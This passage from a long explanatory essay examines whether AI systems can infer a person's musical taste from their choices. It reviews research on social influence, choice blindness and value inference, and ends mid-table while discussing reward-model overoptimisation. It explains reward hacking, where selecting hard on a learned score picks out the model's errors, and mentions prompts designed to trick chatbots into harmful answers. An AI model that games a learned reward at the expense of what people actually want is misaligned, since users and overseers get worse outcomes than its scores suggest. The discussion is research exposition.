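### When the counts are false

In a further experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008, *Leading the Herd Astray*) tested what happens when the displayed popularity is wrong. They let two worlds run for a while, then inverted the rankings. The most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second with the second-last, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity partly became real. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

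In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt argues that such recoveries are typical. After the reversal, the song that had been first started at the bottom of the list. In one world, the later half of participants still downloaded it slightly more than the song that had taken its place (75 downloads to 74), and in the other they downloaded it far more (99 to 58). He also reanalysed the original experiments and found that in 15 of the 16 worlds the ranking of songs was closer to the ranking by appeal in the second half of the downloads than in the first.

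He then ran his own experiment with 5,068 people and seven pairs of options, including songs, wallpapers and modern art. He gave the less popular option in each pair a false head start of about 93% of the votes. The first hundred people chose it about half the time, but the better-liked option eventually took the lead in all seven pairs. For the songs, about 40% of people chose the less popular one whether or not they saw the votes.

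These results don't contradict Music Lab, because van de Rijt studied which option ends up ahead, while Salganik and colleagues measured how far ahead. The recovery depends on people being able to find the better option. In another version of van de Rijt's experiment, people could choose only between options that two earlier participants had picked, and the less popular option took over in two of the seven pairs. A service that hides unpopular songs may create the same problem even if its listeners don't want to follow the crowd.

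### Order and comparison

A judgement can also depend on when it is made. Finalists in the Queen Elisabeth music competition in Brussels draw lots for their turn to play, so their order should have nothing to do with talent. In 1996 the economists Renato Flôres and Victor Ginsburgh found that pianists and violinists who played on the first day tended to finish lower.

The previous item can push a rating in either direction. A face tends to look less attractive after a very attractive one, but people's ratings also drift towards the rating they have just given. Teresa Pegors and colleagues found both effects at once in ratings of faces in 2015. A model could represent them as

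$$r_t = s_t - a\,s_{t-1} + b\,r_{t-1}$$

where $s_t$ is how much the person would like the current face by itself, $r_t$ is the rating, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two effects. If the faces appear in random order and the model leaves out the last two terms, their effects look exactly like noise.

A person's choice can also depend on what else is on offer. Suppose Ana is choosing between a cheap concert ticket at the back and an expensive one near the front. The organiser adds a third ticket that costs as much as the expensive one but is a few rows further back. Hardly anyone should buy it, but it may make the front seat look like a better deal. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that adding such a decoy raised the share of people choosing the option it resembled by about nine percentage points on average. A model that gives each option a fixed score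 can't explain this, because in such a model an extra option can only take choices away from the others.

The decoy effect has replicated poorly outside its original setting. In 2014 Shane Frederick and colleagues found that it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or experienced the options instead of reading numbers in a table. That year Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn found a reliable effect in only 11 of 91 attempts. Decoys therefore probably matter more when Ana compares subscription plans than when she compares songs she has heard.

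A more basic challenge to scoring is that preferences might run in a circle. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people five gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. The chance rose by 1 in 24 and the prize fell by 25 cents from each gamble to the next. The gambles appeared as wheels, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Some people chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better chance between the first and last. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, yet the last to the first.

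Tversky selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because an earlier session suggested that they might have circular preferences. Each then judged every pair 20 times. Tversky concluded that most of the eight did have circular preferences, but Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985 and found statistically convincing evidence for only one student.

Choices can also look circular because of a missing input. Suppose Ana is at the gym, on a train or at home equally often, and has a perfectly consistent ranking in each place:

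| Place | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Gym | A, B, C |
| Train | B, C, A |
| Home | C, A, B |

A person might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A model can't fit these choices with a single set of scores, but it can with a separate set for each of three places, provided its input includes where the person is. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that a mixture of consistent rankings could account for most of the data that other researchers had taken as evidence of circular preferences.

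### Familiarity and famous names

People often come to like things simply by encountering them repeatedly. Robert Bornstein's 1989 review of more than 200 experiments on this mere-exposure effect found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. Repeated exposure doesn't always increase liking for art. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), Aaron Meskin and colleagues showed students paintings by Thomas Kinkade, whose cosy cottages sell well but whom critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, while exposure did not reduce their liking for the Millais paintings. A model therefore needs data on how often Ana has heard a song, and the effect of another hearing may depend on the song.

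Listeners also respond to what they believe about the performer. In 2017 Manuel Anglada-Tort and Daniel Müllensiefen told 72 people that they would hear three different performances of the same piece, each with a text suggesting that the performer had low, medium or high prestige. All three were the same recording. Three-quarters of the listeners believed they had heard different performances, and the texts affected their ratings. A model given only the sound could not have predicted those differences in rating, but a model also given the text that came with each performance could have.

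Such a belief doesn't necessarily distort a judgement. The man in an earlier section who liked Wagner's music partly because he thought Wagner was morally upright may care about a composer's morals. The listeners in Anglada-Tort and Müllensiefen's experiment were mistaken about what they were hearing, so it is easier to say that the texts misled them.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) questioned whether people know what they have chosen. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected.

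*Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that when the chosen and rejected faces were swapped in the original experiment, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% were still undetected afterwards. Some people explained their choice by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the explanations for swapped and genuine choices didn't differ significantly in certainty, emotion or complexity. Johansson and Hall's group named the effect choice blindness.

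In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) repeated the trick in a supermarket. Shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers and had the shoppers sample their choice again. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Many missed the switch between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, and promising shoppers their chosen product as a gift didn't make them notice more often.

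Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) present the most serious challenge to these results in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that people often notice the swap and say nothing. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of colour photographs on a computer, which then showed them the photograph they hadn't chosen in eight of 30 trials. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, looking at a sheet of all the pairs, they identified 84% of the swapped ones, and 83% of those they hadn't mentioned earlier. They rarely picked an unswapped pair, so they weren't just guessing.

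Most of the people who had said nothing explained that they thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not they reported the swap.

The evidence is less clear for black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment. The 23 participants in the second experiment reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of the ones they hadn't reported. Their pupils widened even at swaps they neither reported nor later identified. Unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so some participants may have noticed and forgotten, and others may never have noticed. Neither experiment used a card trick, which would have given people less reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

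Grassi and colleagues' results make it doubtful that people are as ignorant of their own choices as the early experiments suggested. But they also raise a concern about training models on people's explanations. Eight of the ten people who reported no swaps said they had made up reasons for the photograph in front of them, and a program could not detect this from the reasons alone.

A false belief about a past choice may also affect later ones. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used a card trick to mislead participants about which faces they had chosen. When participants rated the same faces and chose between them again, they gave higher ratings than before to the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and were more likely to choose them. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found something like the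 reverse, that people confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they seemed to have reached it by the wrong movement. Their later preferences changed too.

These designs avoid a flaw in older experiments, in which people rated two things, chose one and then rated both again. The chosen item's rating usually rose and the rejected one's fell, which seemed to show that choosing changes taste. But suppose Ana's stable ratings for two songs are 7 and 5, and on a bad day she gives both a 6. She will probably choose the first song, and her next ratings will probably be closer to 7 and 5, although her taste hasn't changed. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out this flaw in 2010. In the card trick, the face people are told they chose is the one they turned down, so the same flaw would push the ratings the other way.

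Asking people to explain a judgement can change it. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams, which expert tasters had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams, and 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one.

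A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues measured students' own satisfaction, which is a better test of what they like than agreement with experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later. One explanation is that people who analyse their reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words. If so, asking Ana to explain her taste could make her answers a worse guide to what she enjoys when she isn't explaining it.

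### Is there a settled taste underneath?

All this evidence fits two interpretations. Ana may have a stable taste, with crowds, order and labels distorting her reports of it. Or she may often have no settled preference until somebody asks, and then work one out from whatever is in front of her. Psychologists call such preferences constructed. In *Preference change through choice*, Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) illustrate their doubts about stable preferences with Eddie Izzard's joke about an inquisitor who offers heretics "Cake or death?" They suggest this is one of the last choices for which people really have stable preferences.

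Both readings allow a computable judgement function. Even if Ana constructs her preferences, she may still follow a regular procedure, and a model given the circumstances could predict the result. The readings differ over whether one of those results is her real taste. On the first reading, a researcher can find her real taste by estimating the effect of each disturbance and subtracting it, but on the second, there may be no underlying taste to find.

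A person's judgements may be consistent with one another even when they depend on an arbitrary starting point. In 2003 Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people how much money they would want for listening to unpleasant noises. They first asked some whether they would do it for 10 cents and others whether they would do it for 50 cents. Those asked about 50 cents then demanded about 60 cents on average, while those asked about 10 cents demanded about 40, but both groups demanded more for longer noises. Zacharias Maniadis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant, so the effect seems possible but its size is uncertain.

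An experiment by Robb Willer and colleagues, which van de Rijt reanalysed, suggests that people have fairly settled responses to large differences between options and are much easier to sway over small ones. People tasted three samples of the same wine, one spoiled with vinegar, after seeing false ratings from four other tasters. When two samples were identical, about 66% preferred the one with the higher false ratings. But when the false ratings favoured the vinegar sample over a clean one, only 17% agreed with them. The recovery of Music Lab's best songs fits the same pattern.

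A stronger test would follow people over time. Researchers could play new songs to two randomly chosen groups and tell them opposite things about each song's popularity. Months later, both groups would choose between the songs again without seeing any popularity information. If the groups' choices had become the same, the information had only changed what people reported. If they still differed, the first hearing had helped to create the preference. The researchers should also repeat the test with songs that people have loved for years. An effect that lasts for new songs but fades for old ones would suggest that taste is constructed at first and then settles.

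The closest existing result is about politics. In 2018 Thomas Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey and asked them to explain the altered answers. Many did, and a week later their attitudes were still shifted toward those answers. This suggests that some of these influences do more than add error to a single answer, though a week is too short to show a permanent change, and the result may not carry over from political opinions to songs.

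## What predicted choices do and do not reveal about values

Suppose somebody overcomes every difficulty described so far and builds a model that predicts all of Ana's choices without error. It correctly predicts that she will always play song A rather than song B. At least three explanations fit:

| What Ana values | How she chooses | What a helpful friend would play |
|---|---|---|
| A more than B | Well | A |
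| B more than A | Badly | B |
| Both equally | From habit | Either |

She might choose badly because she has confused B with a dull track on the same album. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer won't help us tell them apart. If we start by giving them probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%, those probabilities won't change even after she has played A a thousand times, because each explanation predicted every play with certainty.

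### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi$, which gives the action the person takes in each situation. A reward function $R$ represents the person's values by giving every action in every situation a number. The planner $p$ is the procedure that turns values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if

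$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows the behaviour $\pi$ completely and has to find both the planner $p$ and the values $R$. This is like knowing that two numbers add up to 10 and having to say what they are. Any behaviour is compatible with any values, because the planner could be one that ignores the values and always produces $\pi$. For example, Ana's playlist is compatible with her valuing only silence, if her planner ignores that value and produces the playlist anyway.

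Scientists often face several explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the values, and find that three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| Planner | Values | What the pair implies about Ana |
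|---|---|---|
| Always produces her actual choices | 0 for everything | She cares about nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is exactly what she wants |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the opposite of what she wants |

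To see why, suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of Ana's choices is a million bits long. Adding the short instruction "apply the planner to the values" turns any compatible pair into a program that also reproduces her choices, so no pair can be much shorter than a million bits. We can build each absurd pair by adding a few lines to the original program, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else", so these pairs are almost as short as a pair can be.

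A sensible description of Ana would include what she enjoys, how tiredness affects her and how much she follows the crowd. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it would be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias, and her behaviour doesn't determine what is bias and what is value. As evidence, they note that cultures differ over which behaviour is rational and that individuals change their minds about it.

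Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. We can reverse all the values in the sensible description and replace its planner with one that does the worst it can by the reversed values wherever the original did its best. Ana's choices stay the same, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether she loves or hates the music she plays.

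A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description takes a single symbol. The proofs apply to languages that can express simple operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few bits. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't single out the sensible description.

We may still be able to know what Ana likes. People judge each other's preferences every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behaviour. One such assumption might be that somebody who hums along to a song is probably enjoying it.

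### Why better prediction doesn't help

In 2015 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He asked how someone with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any sequence of observations could find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, and he considered it wide open.

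Christiano's reason is that a perfect model of Ana can only pick the songs she would pick, including the ones she picks because she is tired or confused. To choose better than she does, an assistant has to identify which of her choices were mistakes, so he calls the model of her errors "the main affair". Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, can't help here because the predictions are already perfect. Goldberg could check his models against hospital diagnoses, but no record exists of which songs Ana should have chosen.

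Christiano does think the approach works in narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is about right. He gives driving from one place to another as an example, and says the approach probably fails for designing a city. Choosing the next song seems closer to driving.

### What choices reveal if the planner is known

Most research on learning values from behaviour assumes a particular planner. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a reward function unlimited data could determine under that assumption.

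As the first section explained, a person's inconsistency makes the gaps between their scores measurable. If Ana always picks A over B and B over C, scores of 3, 2.5 and 1 fit her choices, but so do scores of 100, 2 and 1. The difference matters if she has to choose between hearing B and tossing a coin for A or C. With the first set of scores, the coin toss is worth 2 on average, which is less than B's 2.5. With the second, it is worth 50.5, which is more than B's 2. If Ana were inconsistent in the way the Bradley–Terry model describes, her choices would settle which set is right, but many other kinds of inconsistency wouldn't.

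An account of a person's values that predicts their choices perfectly in one setting can also fail in another. Suppose Ana's shuffle button plays song C half the time and song D half the time, and her behaviour shows that pressing it is worth 4 to her. She might value each song at 4, or C at 8 and D at 0. If the service then changes the button to play C 90% of the time, pressing it is still worth 4 on the first account but 7.2 on the second. The two accounts therefore disagree about whether she would rather press the button or hear a song worth 5.

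Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fitted all the old behaviour can give an action any value once that action's consequences change. The result depends on letting a song's value vary with how it came to play. A modeller who assumes that Ana likes C equally whether she picked it or the button played it can learn whether she prefers C or D by watching her choose between them.

Choices also depend on beliefs. If Ana skips a song after five seconds, she may dislike it or may wrongly expect a long drum solo. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone determine only differences in value between options, so economists have to make assumptions about either rewards or beliefs to learn about the other. In one example, they assume a server's reward is 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which makes it easier to infer the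 server's beliefs.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who sees only a person's actions may be unable to detect a bias, however long they watch. Suppose Ana enjoys 80% of the jazz tracks she tries, but is so distracted that she fails to notice a quarter of the enjoyable ones, so she learns that jazz is good 60% of the time. If the same distraction affects every other genre, she will behave exactly like an attentive listener who enjoys three-quarters as many tracks in each genre.

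Experiments can expose some biases. Suppose Ana is already confident that she likes jazz, and a service deliberately plays her a run of bad jazz. An unbiased listener would eventually give up on the genre. A listener with confirmation bias, who discounts bad tracks because she expects to like jazz, would keep choosing it. But the test wouldn't expose the distracted listener, because she recognises bad tracks as well as anyone. Biechy and colleagues prove these results for idealised learners, and it is still unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening. Real listeners might also object to a service that deliberately plays them bad songs.

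### When several tastes share one score

AI developers usually train reward models on many people's combined choices without recording who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the model. They prove that if every pair is compared equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to such data ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of being chosen over the others.

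Suppose 55% of listeners rank three songs A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Song A wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the other songs. Song B wins 45% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 72.5%. Song C averages 22.5%. The fitted model therefore scores B highest, although most listeners rank A first. It also predicts that B will beat A about 63% of the time, when B actually wins 45%.

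As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Here, song A would win if song C, which nobody ranks first, were removed.

The count also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone in the larger group claimed to prefer C to B, the averages would become 55% for A, 50% for C and 45% for B, and their favourite would win.

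The Borda winner isn't always a worse choice than the majority's favourite. That depends on how much people like the songs, which their choices don't reveal. Both sets of ratings below produce exactly the same choices:

| Song | Case 1: larger group | Case 1: smaller group | Average | Case 2: larger group | Case 2: smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7.3 | 7 | 1 | 4.3 |
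| B | 2 | 6 | 3.8 | 6 | 9 | 7.35 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 5 | 8 | 6.35 |

On average, listeners get the most pleasure from song A in the first case and from song B in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. But the Bradley–Terry fit recovers that order if hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option independently and in the same way.

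A personal model of Ana removes one source of hidden context, the listener's identity, but her mood can still be hidden. If she is energetic on 55% of evenings and tired on 45%, pooling her choices could produce the same misleading scores as pooling the two groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half the data and the less harmful answer in the other half. On prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, a model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25.1% for one trained on both without labels showing which criterion raters had used.

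Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people disagreed about the answer or judged it by different standards. When the researchers used a score near the bottom of the range, one version of the method scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Developers can use the range to choose which answers to examine, though it doesn't reveal why people disagreed.

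### Liking, choosing and wanting to like

Even if we knew Ana's mood, beliefs and biases, we would still have to decide what counts as her preference. Phil Goetz's LessWrong post *Things you are supposed to like* shows how much the possible answers can differ. Beethoven's *Great Fugue* bores Goetz, but people whose taste he respects praise it extravagantly, so he has listened to it several times in the hope of enjoying it.

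A program that learned from how much Goetz enjoys the *Fugue* wouldn't recommend it, but one that learned from what he plays would, and so would one that learned what he wishes he liked. The music scholar who replied to him suspected that Goetz would rather not have that wish, because it came from social pressure. A program that took this into account might leave the *Fugue* out.

Goetz's future ratings wouldn't show whether the piece is great art or pretentious rubbish, because he expects that he would come to love it in either case if he kept listening. He is therefore afraid to continue. He also says that he is becoming unsure whether he likes it now.

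People sometimes choose what they enjoy for a moment and regret it later. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will take it away.

One model treats a person as two decision-makers. An impulsive one reacts to the latest item and sometimes moves straight on to the next. A reflective one decides whether to continue only when the impulsive one doesn't react. Suppose Ana, on reflection, wants to hear ten songs in a session on average. Each of those is worth 0.5 more to her than whatever else she would be doing, and each extra song is worth 1 less. If there is an 80% chance after each song that impulse carries her on to the next, she hears four extra songs on average.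 Her sessions then average 14 songs and are worth 5 − 4 = 1. Another listener, who never acts on impulse and wants 14 songs on average, has sessions of the same average length, but if each song she wants is also worth 0.5, her sessions are worth 7.

A service that measures average session length can't tell these listeners apart. Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim that every impulse is harmful, and note that refilling a bowl of salad would be fine. They openly state their normative assumption that the reflective decision-maker's preferences are the person's actual ones. That seems right for the crisps, but less so for Goetz, because his reflective wish to like the *Fugue* may come from snobbery, while his boredom is sincere.

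Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that developers of many algorithms make the same mistake as the host. A recommender predicts clicks, although its designers want to know what people prefer. A program that copies radiologists predicts the diagnoses they make in the moment, but hospitals want the judgement they would reach on reflection.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that preferences are the right thing to look for. A preference ranks two options but leaves out the reasons. Ana and Ben may both prefer song A to song B, Ana because it is funny and Ben because it sounds sincere. If the singer then releases a funny but insincere song, a model trained only on their earlier choices can't predict which of them will like it.

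Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences when they need them. People first evaluate the options by several standards, such as humour and sincerity, then weigh these against one another as far as they can, and finally decide. A single score records only the result, and using one means assuming that the weighing always succeeds. Like Sibley, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such standards reduce to simple features. For instance, judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with everything already known in its field.

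A model that predicts people's judgements well may not reveal their reasons. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using ratings of how real 1,367 AI-generated images looked. Several neural networks reached about 80% of the noise ceiling, but they generally differed in which parts of an image mattered to their predictions. Some seemed to track image quality rather than realism. The ratings were averaged over 25 people, but there is no obvious reason to expect a model of one person's taste to be easier to interpret.

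### Adding assumptions about error

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as "no reason for despair", because modest assumptions about planners and values might be enough. Suppose Ana chooses repeatedly between songs A and B, and we assume she picks the one she prefers with 90% probability. If she picks A ten times out of ten, her choices favour A as her preferred song by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, to 1. If we assumed 10% instead, the same choices would favour B by the same odds. The first assumption is far more sensible, but we didn't learn it from the data.

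Random mistakes aren't enough to explain the crisps, so researchers have built models of planning with more realistic limitations. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan part of the way, act and then plan again. Their program can infer a person's goal even when the person fails to achieve it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests extending this idea, called resource rationality, to biases in general by treating them as sensible ways to use limited time and attention.

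This may help with the absurd pairs, but it isn't enough. Assuming that people try to get what they value counts against the pair in which Ana does the opposite of what she wants, but it doesn't exclude the pair in which everything she does is exactly what she wants. A modeller would also need assumptions about what people are likely to value. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. They had considered resource rationality and thought it would be extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that explaining biases by the environment in which humans evolved treats our goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

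Recent programs automate parts of this work. *AutoToM* (2025) selects which beliefs and goals to include in a model of a person, and *MindZero* (2026) infers them while the person is acting, so an assistant can help. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports recovering the values behind people's choices in social games and reliably estimating how uncertain those inferences are. These results show that the inference can work well if the assumptions are right.

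Varied observations can help to check the assumptions. If Ana always plays jazz when Ben is there, she may like jazz or may want to please Ben. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) finds that this kind of ambiguity remains unless the researcher observes the same people in several groups, even if the researcher already knows how altruistic each person is. The post *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* similarly recommends judging estimates of hidden quantities in general by whether they help to predict behaviour in many different situations, not just the one that produced them.

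A program could also learn a person's biases together with their preferences, as Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this was promising, but noted that it still requires assumptions, for example that people are close to rational or that the researcher already knows what they want in some cases. If we ask Ana to find the fastest song on a list, we know what she wants and can see what mistakes she makes. To use those mistakes to interpret what she chooses for pleasure, we would have to assume she makes the same kinds of mistake there.

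Ana may also still be learning what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches somebody learn. If we assume only that her average loss from choosing worse options shrinks towards zero, the observer can do well by treating her latest choice as the best one, but can't learn how much she likes everything else. That requires a stronger assumption, for example that her choices follow a formula like Bradley–Terry while her own estimates of what she likes become accurate.

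### Asking her, or looking inside

Asking Ana whether she prefers A can give us information that her choices don't. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of information reduces the ambiguity whenever each rules out something that the other doesn't. But answering a question is also behaviour, and Christiano's table already contains everything Ana would say. Her answers therefore help only if we assume that she is honest and knows what she prefers, at least on some subjects.

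Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, suggest using algorithms to help people work out what they want. Reflective equilibrium is the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles agree after careful thought. An app might show Ana that she played song A fifty times last month, mostly after midnight, and ask whether she is happy with that. Asking her respects differences between people better than applying a rule about what is good for everyone. But her answer may depend on how the app asks, and Armstrong and Mindermann object that philosophers have never defined reflective equilibrium precisely enough.

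We could also examine how a person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These opposite motives lead to the same call, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. With a human, though, we would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

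### When a rough answer is enough

Skalse and colleagues point out that we don't need to know which explanation is true if the same action is best under all the remaining ones. With the probabilities at the start of this section, a friend who plays song A makes the best available choice 90% of the time, since A is right if Ana prefers it and no worse than B if she is indifferent. If the friend is wrong, Ana loses a few minutes and can ask for something else.

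Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned scores for narrow tasks like this, where people are willing to judge everything on a single scale. For an assistant with broader responsibilities, they propose aiming to meet standards that the people affected have agreed on for its role, instead of aiming to satisfy the user's preferences. A good music teacher might play Goetz the *Great Fugue* once more and explain what to listen for, but wouldn't slip it into every playlist to wear down his resistance.

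## What happens when a learned model of taste is optimised or acted on

If a friend wrongly guesses that Ana will like a song, she loses a few minutes. A music service can take a bigger risk by using a model of her taste to score ten thousand generated songs and play her the highest-scoring one, or to train the generator to make songs that score higher. A song can get a high score because Ana would like it or because the model overrates it, so selecting for high scores also selects for the model's errors.

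### Choosing the best of n

Suppose a model's score for each song is Ana's true liking plus an error. Across the generator's songs, liking and error both average 0, have a standard deviation of 1, follow bell curves and are unrelated. Given two random songs, this model picks the one she likes more 75% of the time, about as often as the music predictors described earlier. The service generates $n$ songs and plays her the top scorer:

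| Songs to choose from | Winner's score | Ana's liking | Winner's score, with glitches | Ana's liking, with glitches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −2.0 |

In the second and third columns, about half of the winner's score is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that in this simple case, the fraction of the gain that is real equals liking's share of the total variance, which is one half here. Ana is less pleased than the model predicts, but having more options to choose from never hurts her.

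The last two columns add a rare flaw. One song in 1,000 contains a glitch that Ana hates, so her liking is −2, but the model scores it 8. Among 1,000 songs there is a 63% chance that at least one has the glitch, and if one does, the service plays a glitched song. Testing the model on random pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because only about one pair in 500 contains a glitched song.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AI researchers call the problem overoptimisation or reward hacking when the target is a learned score.

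### How far a score can be pushed

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues let a large reward model play the part of the human. It chose between pairs of chatbot answers, and they trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then selected answers with the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. As selection became stronger, the true score rose and then fell. For the best of $n$ answers, it followed

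$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the initial gain, $\beta$ the damage from overoptimisation, and $d$ how far the selected answers have moved from the chatbot's usual output. The quantity under the square root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. It implies that the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the score peaked when the system chose the best of 100 answers, the whole gain would be lost when it chose from about five million.

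Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They prove that, in an idealised setting, no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the spread of true scores and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, and it does so very slowly. In their experiments, which also used a large reward model in place of people, the peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only 40%. A curve based on $\ln M$ fitted some of the results almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns diminish quickly on either curve.

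### Songs and pictures made to score well

The developers of *TuneJury*, which predicts about 71% of people's choices between clips, also used it to improve music generators. A generator of this type turns random noise into a track. The developers adjusted the noise in five small steps to raise the score, then compared the tracks with 706 existing pieces of music:

| Generator | *TuneJury* score | Distance from reference music | Match with the text request |
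|---|---|---|---|
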